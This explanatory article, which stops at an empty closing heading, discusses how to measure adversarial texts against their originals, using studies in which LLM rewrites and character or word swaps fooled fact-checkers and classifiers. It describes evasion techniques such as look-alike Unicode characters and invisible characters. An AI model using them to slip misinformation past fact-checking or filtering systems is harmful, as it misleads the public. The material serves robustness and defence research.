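# Measuring how adversarial texts differ from their originals: edit distance, term shifts, parse trees, perplexity and reading ease

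## What an adversarial text is and what can be compared

An adversarial text is a text that someone has altered so that a language system misjudges it, while people still read the same meaning in it. The system might be a spam filter, a program that sorts film reviews by whether they are favourable, or a fact-checker that labels claims as true or false. Researchers produce adversarial texts to find out how easily such systems go wrong, and other people do so to get a message past a filter. The text before the alteration is the *original*, and the two together form a *pair*.

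Five measures, most of them decades old, describe different ways an adversarial text can differ from its original. Levenshtein distance counts the characters that changed. TF-IDF, a way of weighting words, identifies the words that were added or removed. Tree edit distance compares the grammatical structure of sentences. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and the Flesch Reading Ease score uses word and sentence length to estimate how easy a text is to read.

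Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, define an adversarial example as an altered text on which a model fails in a way the attacker specified beforehand, although it handles the original as expected. A text that the model already misjudges therefore cannot be the original for an adversarial example. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, formalize the idea. Let F be the model, x a text that F judges correctly, and x′ the altered text. A goal function G(F, x′) is true when the model errs in the intended way. Constraints C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are true when the alteration stays within certain bounds. The attack succeeds when G and all the constraints are true.

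The goal depends on the system under attack, whereas the constraints depend on the original and adversarial texts. All five measures are calculated from the texts, without the attacked system's output, so a rewrite that fooled a fact-checker can receive the same scores as one that didn't.

### Three kinds of alteration

Take a line that might come from a summary of film reviews, with four altered versions of it:

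- Original: "Critics say the film is bad."
- Character change: "Critics say the film is b@d."
- Word substitution: "Critics say the film is adverse."
- Negation: "Critics say the film is not bad."
- Full rewrite: "Some critics have reportedly suggested that the film might be disappointing."

These sentences are illustrations, and whether any of them would fool a given system depends on the system.

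A *character change* alters characters within a word. Some imitate ordinary typos, so the text seems merely careless. Others replace characters with ones that look similar, such as "cl" for "d".

A *word substitution* replaces single words, usually with near-synonyms, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. "Adverse" is a deliberately poor fit in the invented example. A thesaurus may well list it near "bad", but people don't call a film adverse. Roth and colleagues observe that attacks using synonym lists often fail to identify the sense in which a word is used, so the replacements read strangely. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) includes a similar real example, in which a word-substitution attack on a film review changed "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies". A character change to the same review only turned "graced"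 into "gaced".

A *full rewrite* rephrases the whole text, today usually with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Tonni and colleagues describe phrase and paraphrase attacks as a much smaller and less explored group than the other two, so most older findings about adversarial texts concern small local changes.

The list includes the negation as a warning. It adds one short word but reverses the meaning, so it is not an adversarial text. The full rewrite may also change the meaning, though less severely, because "some", "reportedly" and "might" turn a flat statement into a guarded one. A strict reader could say that the claim has changed, while a lenient one could say that the gist is the same. Definitions of adversarial text do not specify how much change in meaning is acceptable, and much depends on what the text is for.

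The kinds of alteration are also not always easy to tell apart in the finished text. They are named for how they work, but a measure uses only the result. Morris and colleagues show a one-line review beginning "Skip the film", in which an attack replaced "film" with "films" and flipped the classifier's verdict. The attack substituted a word, but the two texts differ by a single letter, so someone who saw only the texts could just as well take the change for a typo.

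### Why text has no invisible change

Research on adversarial examples took much of its vocabulary from work on images, where the central idea is a change too small to see. A digital image is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and an attacker can shift many of those numbers slightly without visibly changing the picture. Tonni and colleagues point out that this is simple to test by showing a viewer the two images side by side and asking whether they differ.

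Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts because it consists of separate symbols. For example, there is no word partway between "bad" and "bed". Any edit replaces, adds or removes at least one whole symbol, and a reader who has both versions can find it. Morris and colleagues conclude that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. The one exception is changing how a computer encodes characters. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), earlier researchers did this to produce sentences that look identical on screen but still fool classifiers.

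Roth and colleagues describe changes that use look-alike symbols as either almost indistinguishable or very obvious, depending on the font and the symbol. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) reports that visually similar characters affected people only mildly or not at all, while the performance of language systems dropped substantially. For an adversarial text, it matters that people can easily read "b@d", even though they can plainly see the change.

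With images, a researcher can limit the size of a change and be fairly confident that anything under the limit looks the same to people. Text has no equivalent invisible change, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it alters the meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, and a complete rephrasing can leave its meaning nearly intact. No single distance is therefore enough for text, so researchers report several numbers that describe different things.

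### The four constraints

If changes to a text are nearly always visible, we need another criterion for which changes count. Morris and colleagues propose four constraints and illustrate each by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" so that it breaks the constraint.

The first is *meaning*, which they call semantics. The altered text has to mean the same as the original, which "a winter's day" does not. This constraint is meant to keep the right answer the same. If the meaning has changed, the system may be correct to change its answer, in which case there is no error to exploit. But the right answer can change even when the meaning doesn't. For example, if a system has to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the sense of a passage but can change the correct label.

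The second is *grammar*. "Shall I compares thee" is still intelligible, but it contains a mistake that the original did not. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a plagiarism checker needs to avoid such mistakes, but a spammer may not care.

The third constraint, *overlap*, limits how much the two texts may differ as strings of characters. The example that violates it contains "conpp$haaare" and "5umm3r's", which a patient reader can decode but which are many edits away from the original. Levenshtein distance is a standard way to enforce the constraint, usually by setting a maximum.

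The fourth is *non-suspicion*, which means that the text must not look tampered with. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but it mixes the modern "gonna" with the archaic "thee", so a reader may suspect tampering. Context matters here too, since a sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework could look very odd in an academic paper.

An attack need not meet all four. Morris and colleagues mention people who download an illegally distributed document and know it has been altered, but don't mind as long as they can read it. Tonni and colleagues cite a similar argument that an offensive message meant to get past a web filter only has to remain offensive to its readers. They contrast this with a phishing email, which must get past a spam filter and also convince a person.

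In the classification by Morris and colleagues, synonym attacks aim to meet all four constraints, character attacks give up grammar, and paraphrase attacks give up overlap. Two well-known synonym attacks often missed their aims when the same researchers asked people to rate the results. The classification still helps in interpreting the measures, because a large Levenshtein distance is expected for a full rewrite but would be a fault in a text that is supposed to contain one typo.

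The five measures cover the four constraints unevenly. Levenshtein distance relates directly to overlap, and perplexity may indirectly detect broken grammar or odd wording. None of the five tests meaning, so they would not reveal that a rewrite had become false. A study that relies on them needs a separate check that the adversarial texts still make the same claim as their originals.

### What each measure needs

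The measures also differ in what one has to feed into them, and this decides which comparisons are possible.

Levenshtein distance and tree edit distance each compare the original with the adversarial text and return one number, which is zero when the two are identical in the respect measured. In their ordinary form, which weights insertions and deletions equally, both distances stay the same if the two texts are swapped. They can therefore show that a text moved far from its original, but not whether it became simpler or more elaborate.

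Tree edit distance compares parse trees. A *parse tree* is a diagram of a sentence's grammatical structure, with phrases as inner nodes and words as leaves, and is produced by a program called a parser. In the original example, "the film" is a noun phrase and "is bad" is a verb phrase. Together they form a clause inside the larger sentence beginning "Critics say". Swapping "bad" for "adverse" should change only one leaf, whereas the full rewrite needs new branches for "have reportedly suggested" and "might be".

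TF-IDF multiplies a word's frequency in a document by a weight that is larger the fewer documents contain the word. Using it to compare originals with adversarial texts requires a collection of each. It adds little for a single pair, where a reader can already see that "adverse" has replaced "bad". With several hundred texts in each collection, it can identify words that are used more throughout one collection than the other. The difference in a word's weight or frequency between the two collections is its *term shift*.

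Perplexity and Flesch Reading Ease are each computed on one text at a time. For a measure m, an original o and its adversarial text a, the *change score* is m(a) − m(o). It can be negative, unlike a distance. A negative change score on Flesch Reading Ease means that the text became harder to read by that formula, and a negative change score on perplexity means that it became more predictable.

Perplexity depends on a *language model*, a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. After "Critics say the film is", a model trained on ordinary English should give "bad" a much higher probability than "adverse". Perplexity is usually measured with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is small by present standards. The model processes text as *tokens*, each of which may be a complete word or part of one. Common words tend to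 be single tokens, while an unusual string such as "b@d" usually breaks into several. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average negative log-probability per token, so it depends partly on how the text is divided into tokens.

Levenshtein and tree distances depend on how the texts are paired. If each adversarial text were matched with the wrong original, these distances would become meaningless. The TF-IDF comparison would not change, because it does not use the pairing, and neither would the average perplexity or average reading ease of either side. For these last two measures, a study can report one average for the originals and one for the adversarial texts. The difference between them equals the average change score, provided that both averages cover the same pairs. The two quantities can differ if the average for the originals includes texts that have no adversarial partner.

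### A study that used all five measures

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) applied all five measures to one set of full rewrites. The originals were political claims of one or two sentences from LIAR-New, a dataset of 1,957 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. LIAR-New also records whether each claim contains enough context to check it, with 927 claims labelled "possible" to verify, 581 "hard" and 449 "impossible". The team dropped the impossible claims, reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to true and false, and sampled 500 claims.

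An LLM rewrote the claims, and the team submitted the rewrites to four automated fact-checking systems, each of which looks for evidence and then compares the claim with it. ICL and Verifact are research systems that search the web through Google and use a language model to judge the claim. ClaimBuster is an older system that matches claims by their wording. Perplexity is a commercial service with live web search. It is unrelated to the perplexity measure, though both appear in the table below.

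A rewrite counted as successful if the system misjudged it and it passed automatic checks on meaning and coherence. The team counted ClaimBuster's answer "not enough info" as a misjudgement, so some successes against that system are cases in which it gave no verdict.

The table covers only successful rewrites, and the number of texts per row varies widely. In the first version of the study, from 2025, the team calculated success rates over the claims that a system had judged correctly before they were altered. ICL judged 71.20% of the 500 claims correctly and then failed on 30.35% of those, or roughly 108 rewrites. The same calculation gives about 166 for Verifact, 296 for ClaimBuster and 86 for Perplexity.

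The columns contain averages of the following:

- BERTScore: similarity in meaning between rewrite and original, as a language model represents their tokens; higher means closer, and a rewrite needed at least 0.77 to count.
- Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the rewrite.
- Parse-tree distance: the edit distance between the parse trees of the two texts.
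- Text length: the number of characters.
- Perplexity: how predictable the text is to GPT-2; lower means more predictable.
- Flesch Reading Ease: a score from words per sentence and syllables per word; higher means easier.

| Texts | BERTScore | Levenshtein distance | Parse-tree distance | Text length | Perplexity | Flesch Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | – | – | 103.29 | 207.17 | 64.40 |
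| Rewrites that fooled ICL | 0.8394 | 85.7204 | 0.3287 | 159.46 | 73.06 | 39.91 |
| Rewrites that fooled Verifact | 0.8382 | 85.4274 | 0.3212 | 154.68 | 101.34 | 39.58 |
| Rewrites that fooled ClaimBuster | 0.8550 | 69.5565 | 0.3050 | 132.34 | 110.56 | 43.48 |
| Rewrites that fooled Perplexity (the service) | 0.8376 | 82.6296 | 0.3265 | 148.34 | 88.84 | 43.28 |

The first three columns have no entry for the originals because those measures need two texts. TF-IDF has no column because it produces a list of words for the originals and another for the adversarial texts.

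The numbers in the 2026 table are all the same as in the 2025 version. The earlier version describes the sample only as a random selection of 500 claims, and the later one adds that the team stratified the selection to keep the dataset's proportions of true and false claims.

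## Levenshtein distance: how many characters changed

Levenshtein distance counts each insertion, deletion or substitution of a character as one edit. Spaces and punctuation count as characters. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein described the measure in 1966.

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the length of the shortest sequence of single-character edits that turns one into the other. Turning "bad" into "b@d" takes one substitution, and adding "not" to a sentence takes four insertions (three letters and a space). The distance from "bad" to "adverse" is harder to see because many sequences of edits lead from one to the other.

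### Finding the shortest sequence of edits

Trying every sequence of edits would take far too long. The standard method, which Robert Wagner and Michael Fischer published in 1974, first computes the distances between the beginnings of the two texts, then uses them to compute the distance between the full texts.

Let a and b be the texts, with lengths m and n, and let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of a and the first j characters of b. If one of these beginnings is empty, the only option is to insert or delete everything in the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Otherwise:

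D(i, j) = min { D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c }

Here c is 0 if character i of a is the same as character j of b, and 1 if it isn't. The three terms stand for deleting a character of a, inserting a character of b, and pairing the two characters with each other. For "bad" and "adverse", the recurrence fills this table:

| | (empty) | a | d | v | e | r | s | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
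| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| d | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The bottom right cell holds the distance, 6. Tracing back from it to the top left recovers the edits: delete "b", keep "a" and "d", then insert "v", "e", "r", "s" and "e". The rest of the sentence is the same in both versions, so the distance between the full sentences is also 6.

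The table has about m × n cells, and the running time is proportional to that product. For one-sentence claims, the time is negligible. Two articles of 5,000 characters each require 25 million cells, which is still manageable for one pair, but the time adds up over a large collection.

### Characters or words

The same method works on any sequence, so it can count edits to words instead of characters. Here are both counts for the altered versions of "Critics say the film is bad." The word counts ignore capitalization. Each share is the distance divided by the length of the longer text.

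| Altered version | Character distance | Share of characters | Word distance | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…is b@d." | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.17 |
| "…is not bad." | 4 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.14 |
| "…is adverse." | 6 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Full rewrite | 52 | 0.68 | 8 | 0.73 |

The negation is the only one of the four that reverses the meaning, but neither count is enough to identify it. It falls between the typo and the near-synonym in characters changed, and ties with both in words changed.

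A small distance doesn't mean a small effect on the system. Morris and colleagues reported a change from "film" to "films", which is one insertion in a 53-character review.

Characters are the right unit for typos and look-alike symbols, because word distance counts a one-letter typo the same as a completely different word. Words are the better unit for word substitutions. Replacing "bad" with "poor" takes 4 character edits and replacing it with "adverse" takes 6, but that difference reflects spelling, not how well either word fits. If an attack only replaces words one for one, the word distance is the number of words replaced, and dividing it by the number of words in the text gives the share changed. That share is also the natural figure to compare with how suspicious readers are of the text.

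Full rewrites are more awkward to measure. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, ran the Wagner-Fischer method on tokens to find what an LLM had changed. In one example, the LLM rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" by changing "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". That makes six word edits, but only three changes once neighbouring edits are grouped. The grouped count is probably closer to what a person would report after comparing the sentences, though it counts a replaced word and a replaced clause equally.

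### How length limits the distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is at least the difference between their lengths, because each insertion or deletion changes the length by one and a substitution leaves it unchanged. The distance is at most the length of the longer text, because one can substitute every character of the shorter text and insert the rest.

The original sentence has 28 characters and the full rewrite has 76, so their distance must lie between 48 and 76, whatever the words are. The actual distance is 52, from 48 insertions and 4 substitutions. This is very near the minimum, even though the two sentences share little wording. Levenshtein distance uses the alignment with the fewest edits, and a long text offers many places to match a letter by chance. Here, the alignment pairs the "a" of "say" with the "a" of "have".

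Length can even make the raw distance smaller for an unrelated sentence than for a rewrite that keeps the gist. "Buses to the coast are slow." also has 28 characters but has nothing to do with film critics. Changing the original into it word by word takes 21 edits, so its distance from the original is at most 21, while the rewrite's distance is 52.

### Dividing by length

The obvious remedy is a normalised distance, but there are several lengths to divide by:

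- The longer of the two texts. The upper bound guarantees a result between 0 and 1, and the full rewrite scores 52/76, or 0.68.
- The original. This gives the number of edits per original character, which is 52/28, or 1.86. There is no upper limit, since a rewrite can be any length.
- Both texts together. The rewrite scores 52/104, or 0.50. Two texts of equal length can never score more than 0.50 on this scale, however different they are.

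Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a number that is easy to interpret, but it isn't a proper metric. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the raw distance as a proper metric, which means, among other things, that going from one text to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The normalised distance can break this rule. For example, "ab" and "ba" are 2 edits apart, which gives 2/2 = 1. Each is one insertion away from "aba", so going through "aba" gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. If d is the raw distance and m and n are the lengths of the two texts, the formula 2d/(m + n + d) restores the rule and still runs from 0 to 1. The choice matters little for a table of averages, but it can affect a method that clusters texts by distance.

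Whichever divisor a study uses, readers need to know what an unrelated text would score. The score will usually be less than 1, because English sentences share spaces, common letters and words like "the". The sentence about buses scores at most 21/28, or 0.75, which isn't far above the full rewrite's 0.68. One invented pair isn't enough for a baseline, but a study can calculate one from its own data by matching each rewrite with the wrong original and averaging the distances. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether 0.55 means that half the text has survived or that the two texts share only what most English sentences have in common.

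### The fact-checking rewrites, adjusted for length

In the fact-checking study by Bethany and colleagues, the average distance ran from 69.6 characters for the rewrites that fooled ClaimBuster to 85.7 for those that fooled ICL, a gap of 23%. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), the first version of that study, treats the high values as evidence of extensive changes to the wording. The rewrites also differ in length, however. The last three columns here are calculated from the published averages, with 103.29 characters as the average length of an original:

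| System fooled | Distance | Rewrite length | Distance ÷ rewrite length | Added length | Distance minus added length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 85.72 | 159.46 | 0.538 | 56.17 | 29.55 |
| Verifact | 85.43 | 154.68 | 0.552 | 51.39 | 34.04 |
| ClaimBuster | 69.56 | 132.34 | 0.526 | 29.05 | 40.51 |
| Perplexity (the service) | 82.63 | 148.34 | 0.557 | 45.05 | 37.58 |

After division by rewrite length, all four systems fall between 0.526 and 0.557. The gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 23% to 6%, and ICL drops from first place to third. Most of the apparent difference between the systems therefore comes from the length of their rewrites. The study gives only one average length for the originals, so dividing by that instead would have left the 23% gap unchanged.

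These figures are ratios of averages, which approximate the average of the individual ratios. Suppose one rewrite has a distance of 10 and a length of 20, and another has a distance of 90 and a length of 100. Their ratios are 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7, but the ratio of the averages is 50/60, or 0.83. This error could well be larger than the remaining differences between the systems, so their order within that narrow range means little.

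The last column subtracts the lower bound, which is the added length, from the distance. This leaves the number of substitutions plus twice the number of deletions, a rough measure of how much of the original text was lost. By this measure, ClaimBuster comes first and ICL last. The longer ICL rewrites had more room for chance matches, however, so the ClaimBuster rewrites did not necessarily alter the originals most. The systems were also fooled on different sets of claims, whose originals may not average 103.29 characters. Still, since a reasonable correction for length can reverse the order, the raw distances are weak evidence that any of these systems required heavier rewriting than the others.

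### What the count gets wrong

Some changes that look small to a reader require many edits. "The film is bad, critics say" uses the same words as the original, but the word distance is 4 out of 6 because the method has no operation for moving text. It has to delete "critics say" at the front and insert it again at the end. When the method counts characters, moving a passage can add up to twice its length to the distance. Przybyła and colleagues found in their own data that passages recorded as pure additions or deletions were often text that the LLM had moved. Swapping two neighbouring letters, one of the most common typos, counts as 2 edits.

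Levenshtein distance counts every substitution equally, whether or not the new character looks like the old one. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) gives the example of "call" written as "ca||", and argues that the low distance reflects how hard the change may be to notice. The distance is 2, but "caxx" is also at distance 2 from "call", and nobody would read it as "call".

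Invisible characters can make the Levenshtein distance large even when two texts look identical. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a "zero-width space" that takes up no room on screen. Each one inserted adds 1 to the distance.

Unicode also allows two ways of writing some letters. The "é" in "café" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent mark, and most programs would count 2 edits between the two versions of the word. The difference can arise without any attack when a text passes through different software.

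Converting both texts to the same Unicode form before comparing them prevents an accented letter from counting as changed just because it is encoded differently. The conversion keeps a Latin "a" distinct from the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it, which is useful because that substitution may be the attack. Removing invisible characters is riskier because they may be the change that fooled the system.

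The distance also depends on whether changes to capitals and spacing count. Many attack programs lose the original capitals and spacing by accident, so the scoring method in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* ignores both. A published distance is hard to reproduce unless the study states all of these choices.

### From a limit to a score

Setting a maximum Levenshtein distance is the usual way to enforce the overlap constraint. Morris and colleagues consider this useful when the attacker is willing to introduce misspellings. Nearly all full rewrites would exceed the maximum.

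Setting the limit is difficult in any case. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* points out that there is no easy way to choose a threshold that guarantees the right answer stays the same, and asks how many words one could swap in a real news story before it stopped being credible. Its testing framework, BODEGA, avoids the threshold. It requires the system's answer to change, and then grades the altered text by how similar it is to the original:

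BODEGA score = confusion × meaning similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the system's answer changed and 0 if it didn't. Meaning similarity comes from BLEURT, a language model trained to rate how closely two sentences agree in meaning. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text. The score for an attack method is the average over all the texts it tried to alter, including those where it failed.

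The framework's evaluation covered eight attack methods against four kinds of misinformation classifier. Three of the fact-checking results, averaged over the classifiers, show how the factors interact. The two similarity columns cover only the texts where the classifier's answer changed.

| Method | Kind of alteration | Confusion | Meaning similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
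| DeepWordBug | Character change | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Word substitution | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| SCPN | Full rewrite | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

SCPN, a paraphrasing program from 2018, changed the classifiers' answers more than twice as often as DeepWordBug but scored about a quarter as high, partly because its paraphrases had low character similarity to the originals. Without that factor, SCPN would score about 0.20, still below DeepWordBug's 0.26. Its paraphrases also received low BLEURT scores, which measure similarity in meaning.

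For better rewrites, though, the character factor would be decisive. The rewrites in the fact-checking study have a normalised distance of about 0.54, or a character similarity of about 0.46, so even if every one had fooled its target and kept the meaning perfectly, their BODEGA score would be only about 0.46, below BERT-ATTACK's 0.57. This isn't a direct comparison, because the datasets and target systems differ. But anyone who ranks attacks by BODEGA score is treating closeness to the original's spelling as a virtue, which is questionable for full rewrites.

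Across all four tasks, SCPN's character similarity ranged from 0.48 on single sentences down to 0.02 on whole news articles, while the other seven methods stayed between 0.87 and 1.00. Two English texts of similar length would have a similarity above 0.02 by chance. SCPN's output was probably far shorter than the article, which would push the distance close to its maximum because the distance is always at least the difference in length.

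### Guarantees within a distance

Testing a system with known attacks can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. A *robustness certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier will give the same answer for every text within a certain distance of a given one, and that distance is called the *certified radius*.

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) developed LipsLev, a method for calculating how many single-character edits a text can undergo with no change in the classifier's answer. A classifier scores each possible answer, and the margin is the top score minus the second-highest. If one edit can never change the margin by more than G, a text with margin g is safe for about g/G edits, rounded down. They derived a value for G from the classifier's internal weights and trained classifiers so that G was at most 1.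 With a margin of 2.3, for example, no two edits could change the answer.

LipsLev's guarantees are strict but cover only small edit distances. On AG-News, a collection of short news texts sorted by topic, the best LipsLev classifier was right for 74.80% of texts. It was both right and certified for 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. Trying every possible single edit showed that 62.07% were in fact safe at distance 1, so LipsLev fails to certify many texts whose classification no single edit could change. But the exhaustive check took about 29 seconds on average, compared with 0.01 seconds for LipsLev, and was not feasible at distance 2.

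Longer texts were easier to certify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because one changed character probably alters the meaning less in a longer text. People divide the distance by length for the same reason.

LipsLev works only for convolutional networks, an older design that reads text through a sliding window, and not for transformers, the design behind today's LLMs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this family of methods, calls LipsLev a first step in applying them to language.

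*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, which works with transformers and counts whole words. It makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes most of the words in each at random, classifies what is left of each copy and counts the results as votes. At a deletion rate of 90%, an altered word is missing from 90% of the copies and can't affect their votes. If an attacker alters r words, all of them are missing from a share 0.9ʳ of the copies. The answer is guaranteed not to change as long as the winning label's lead, as a share of all votes, is at least 2(1 − 0.9ʳ). Even a unanimous vote therefore gives a guaranteed radius of only 6 words. The guarantee also covers inserted and deleted words, and it holds with 95% confidence because it rests on a sample of votes.

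Median radii were 2 words for AG-News, whose texts average 38 words, and 6 words for a collection of spam and ordinary emails, which average 228 words. Earlier certificates often covered only substitutions. *CluCERT* (2025) still does, defining its radius as the number of positions at which two texts have different tokens. Huang and colleagues point out that inserting a single word voids such a guarantee.

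A follow-up, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), deleted a larger share of the words in longer texts. This raised the average radius by more than 50% and the median number of texts covered by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the earlier spam results, a radius of 6 words covered about 10³⁸ texts, so each word of radius multiplied the number of texts by more than a million on average. At that rate, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only four or five more words.

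A certificate that covers a few word edits gives little information about full rewrites. The invented rewrite is 8 word edits from a six-word original, and 70 to 86 character edits is far more than LipsLev can certify. The guarantee also covers every text within the radius, including those with a different meaning. One inserted letter turns "typical" into "atypical". Similarly, a film-review classifier certified for one word edit around "Critics say the film is bad" must give the same answer for "Critics say the film is not bad". *AdaptDel* lists this mismatch among its limitations, calling edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

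## TF-IDF: which words were gained and lost

Levenshtein distance measures how much of a text changed but doesn't identify the words involved. TF-IDF, a method from document search, can identify them across whole collections of originals and adversarial texts.

### Why rare words count for more

The *term frequency*, tf(t, d), is the number of times word t occurs in document d. Alone, it is a poor guide to what a document is about, because the most frequent words in almost any English text are words like "the" and "of". TF-IDF therefore multiplies it by the *inverse document frequency*, or idf, which is larger for words found in fewer documents.

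The second factor goes back to Spärck Jones (1972), who argued in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* that a search system should judge how specific a word is by how many documents use it, not by what it means. In a test collection about information science, the stem "index-" occurred in 199 of 797 documents, so matching it did little to narrow a search. But dropping the most frequent terms from search requests lowered the highest share of relevant documents that a search could find in that collection from 75% to 25%.

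She solved this by keeping frequent terms but giving them less weight. A term's weight is f(N) − f(n) + 1, where N is the number of documents in the collection, n is the number that contain the term, and f(x) is the smallest whole number m for which 2ᵐ is at least x. In a collection of 200 documents, a term found in 90 of them has weight 2 and a term found in 3 has weight 7. Even a term found in all 200 has weight 1. The name "inverse document frequency" came later, according to Robertson (2004).

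Stanford NLP's *Inverse document frequency* gives the usual textbook form today, idf(t) = log(N / df(t)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and df(t) is the number that contain t. The formula counts documents because total occurrences can hide how widely a word is spread. In a collection of 806,791 Reuters news stories, "try" and "insurance" each occur about 10,400 times, but "try" appears in 8,760 stories and "insurance" in only 3,997, so "insurance" is more useful for distinguishing stories.

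### The formula with only two documents

In *CAMOUFLAGE*, the 2025 version of the fact-checking study, Bethany, Chiang and their co-authors joined all the originals into one document and all the adversarial rewrites into another. They weighted the words with TfidfVectorizer, a tool from the programming library scikit-learn, and compared the two documents. The originals used "says", "and", "are", "people" and "because" more. The rewrites used more of "that", "as", "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially".

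The word "and" is an odd entry on such a list. With this many texts on each side, it almost certainly occurs in both documents, and the textbook formula then gives it a weight of ln(2/2) = 0. Every other shared word also gets a weight of zero, however unevenly the two sides use it, so only words absent from one side could stand out.

The lists must therefore come from a different formula, and there are several in use. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, a chapter of the library's user guide, describes two of its own and also quotes a "standard textbook" version that differs from Stanford's. With two documents, each formula can produce only two values:

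| Version | idf | Word in both documents | Word in only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spärck Jones, 1972 | f(N) − f(n) + 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stanford textbook | ln(N / df) | 0 | 0.69 |
| Textbook version quoted by scikit-learn | ln(N / (1 + df)) | −0.41 | 0 |
| scikit-learn without smoothing | ln(N / df) + 1 | 1 | 1.69 |
| scikit-learn default | ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The formula in the third row would be useless here because it gives zero weight to exactly the words that occur on only one side. The last two formulas add 1 at the end so that words found in every document still count, as described in the documentation for scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*. The default also acts as if one extra document contained every word once, which prevents division by zero.

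Suppose that "says" occurs 20 times in the originals and 5 times in the rewrites, while "reportedly" occurs 0 times and 12 times. Before any adjustment for length, the weights are:

| Word | Textbook: originals | Textbook: rewrites | Term shift | Default: originals | Default: rewrites | Term shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| says | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| reportedly | 0 | 8.3 | +8.3 | 0 | 16.9 | +16.9 |

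A word has the same idf in both documents, so idf can change the word's rank but not whether it counts as gained or lost. Under the default setting, idf only raises the weight of words that appear in just one document, by 41%. Comparing plain frequencies, without idf, would probably produce much the same lists.

If each text is treated as a separate document, idf gives less weight to words that appear in many texts. With 500 originals and 500 rewrites, a word found in 12 of the 1,000 texts would have a default idf weight of 5.3 in scikit-learn, and a word found in 300 would have 2.2. The researcher may or may not want this much more emphasis on rare words. For very short texts, such as one-sentence claims, TF-IDF values tend to be noisy, and recording only whether a word occurs is more stable, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

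### Length and spelling

The rewrites in the fact-checking study are 28% to 54% longer than the originals, so raw counts would make it seem that many words were gained. By default, scikit-learn adjusts for length by dividing each document's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, rather than by its word count.

A word can seem to have been lost only because another word became more common. Suppose two pools of 100 words each contain "people" 6 times. In the first pool, the other 94 words are all different. In the second, "the" occurs 20 times and the remaining 74 words are all different. Ignoring idf, the weight of "people" is 6/√130 = 0.53 in the first pool and 6/√510 = 0.27 in the second, although its share is 6% in both. Dividing by the total instead avoids this problem, and the library offers that as an option.

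The defaults for splitting text into words also affect the result. Scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer* converts everything to lower case, keeps only strings of two or more letters or digits, and treats all punctuation as a gap. "B@d" splits into "b" and "d", both too short to keep, so this change would appear only as a loss of "bad". Expanding "doesn't" to "does not" would appear as a loss of "doesn" and a gain of "does" and "not". If an attacker replaced the "a" in "bad" with its Cyrillic look-alike, the output would list "bad" among the lost words and an identical-looking word among the gained ones.

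Ordinary typos produce many different strings that each occur once. One remedy is to count short sequences of characters instead of words. In an example from scikit-learn, "words" and the misspelling "wprds" don't match as words, but they share four of the eight different two-character sequences found in either (counting the spaces at both ends).

Using a *stop-word list* to remove very common words before counting would defeat the purpose here, because these words can show a lot about a text's style even though they contribute little to its topic. Most such lists include "and", and probably also "are", "that" and "as".

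### What the fact-checking lists can support

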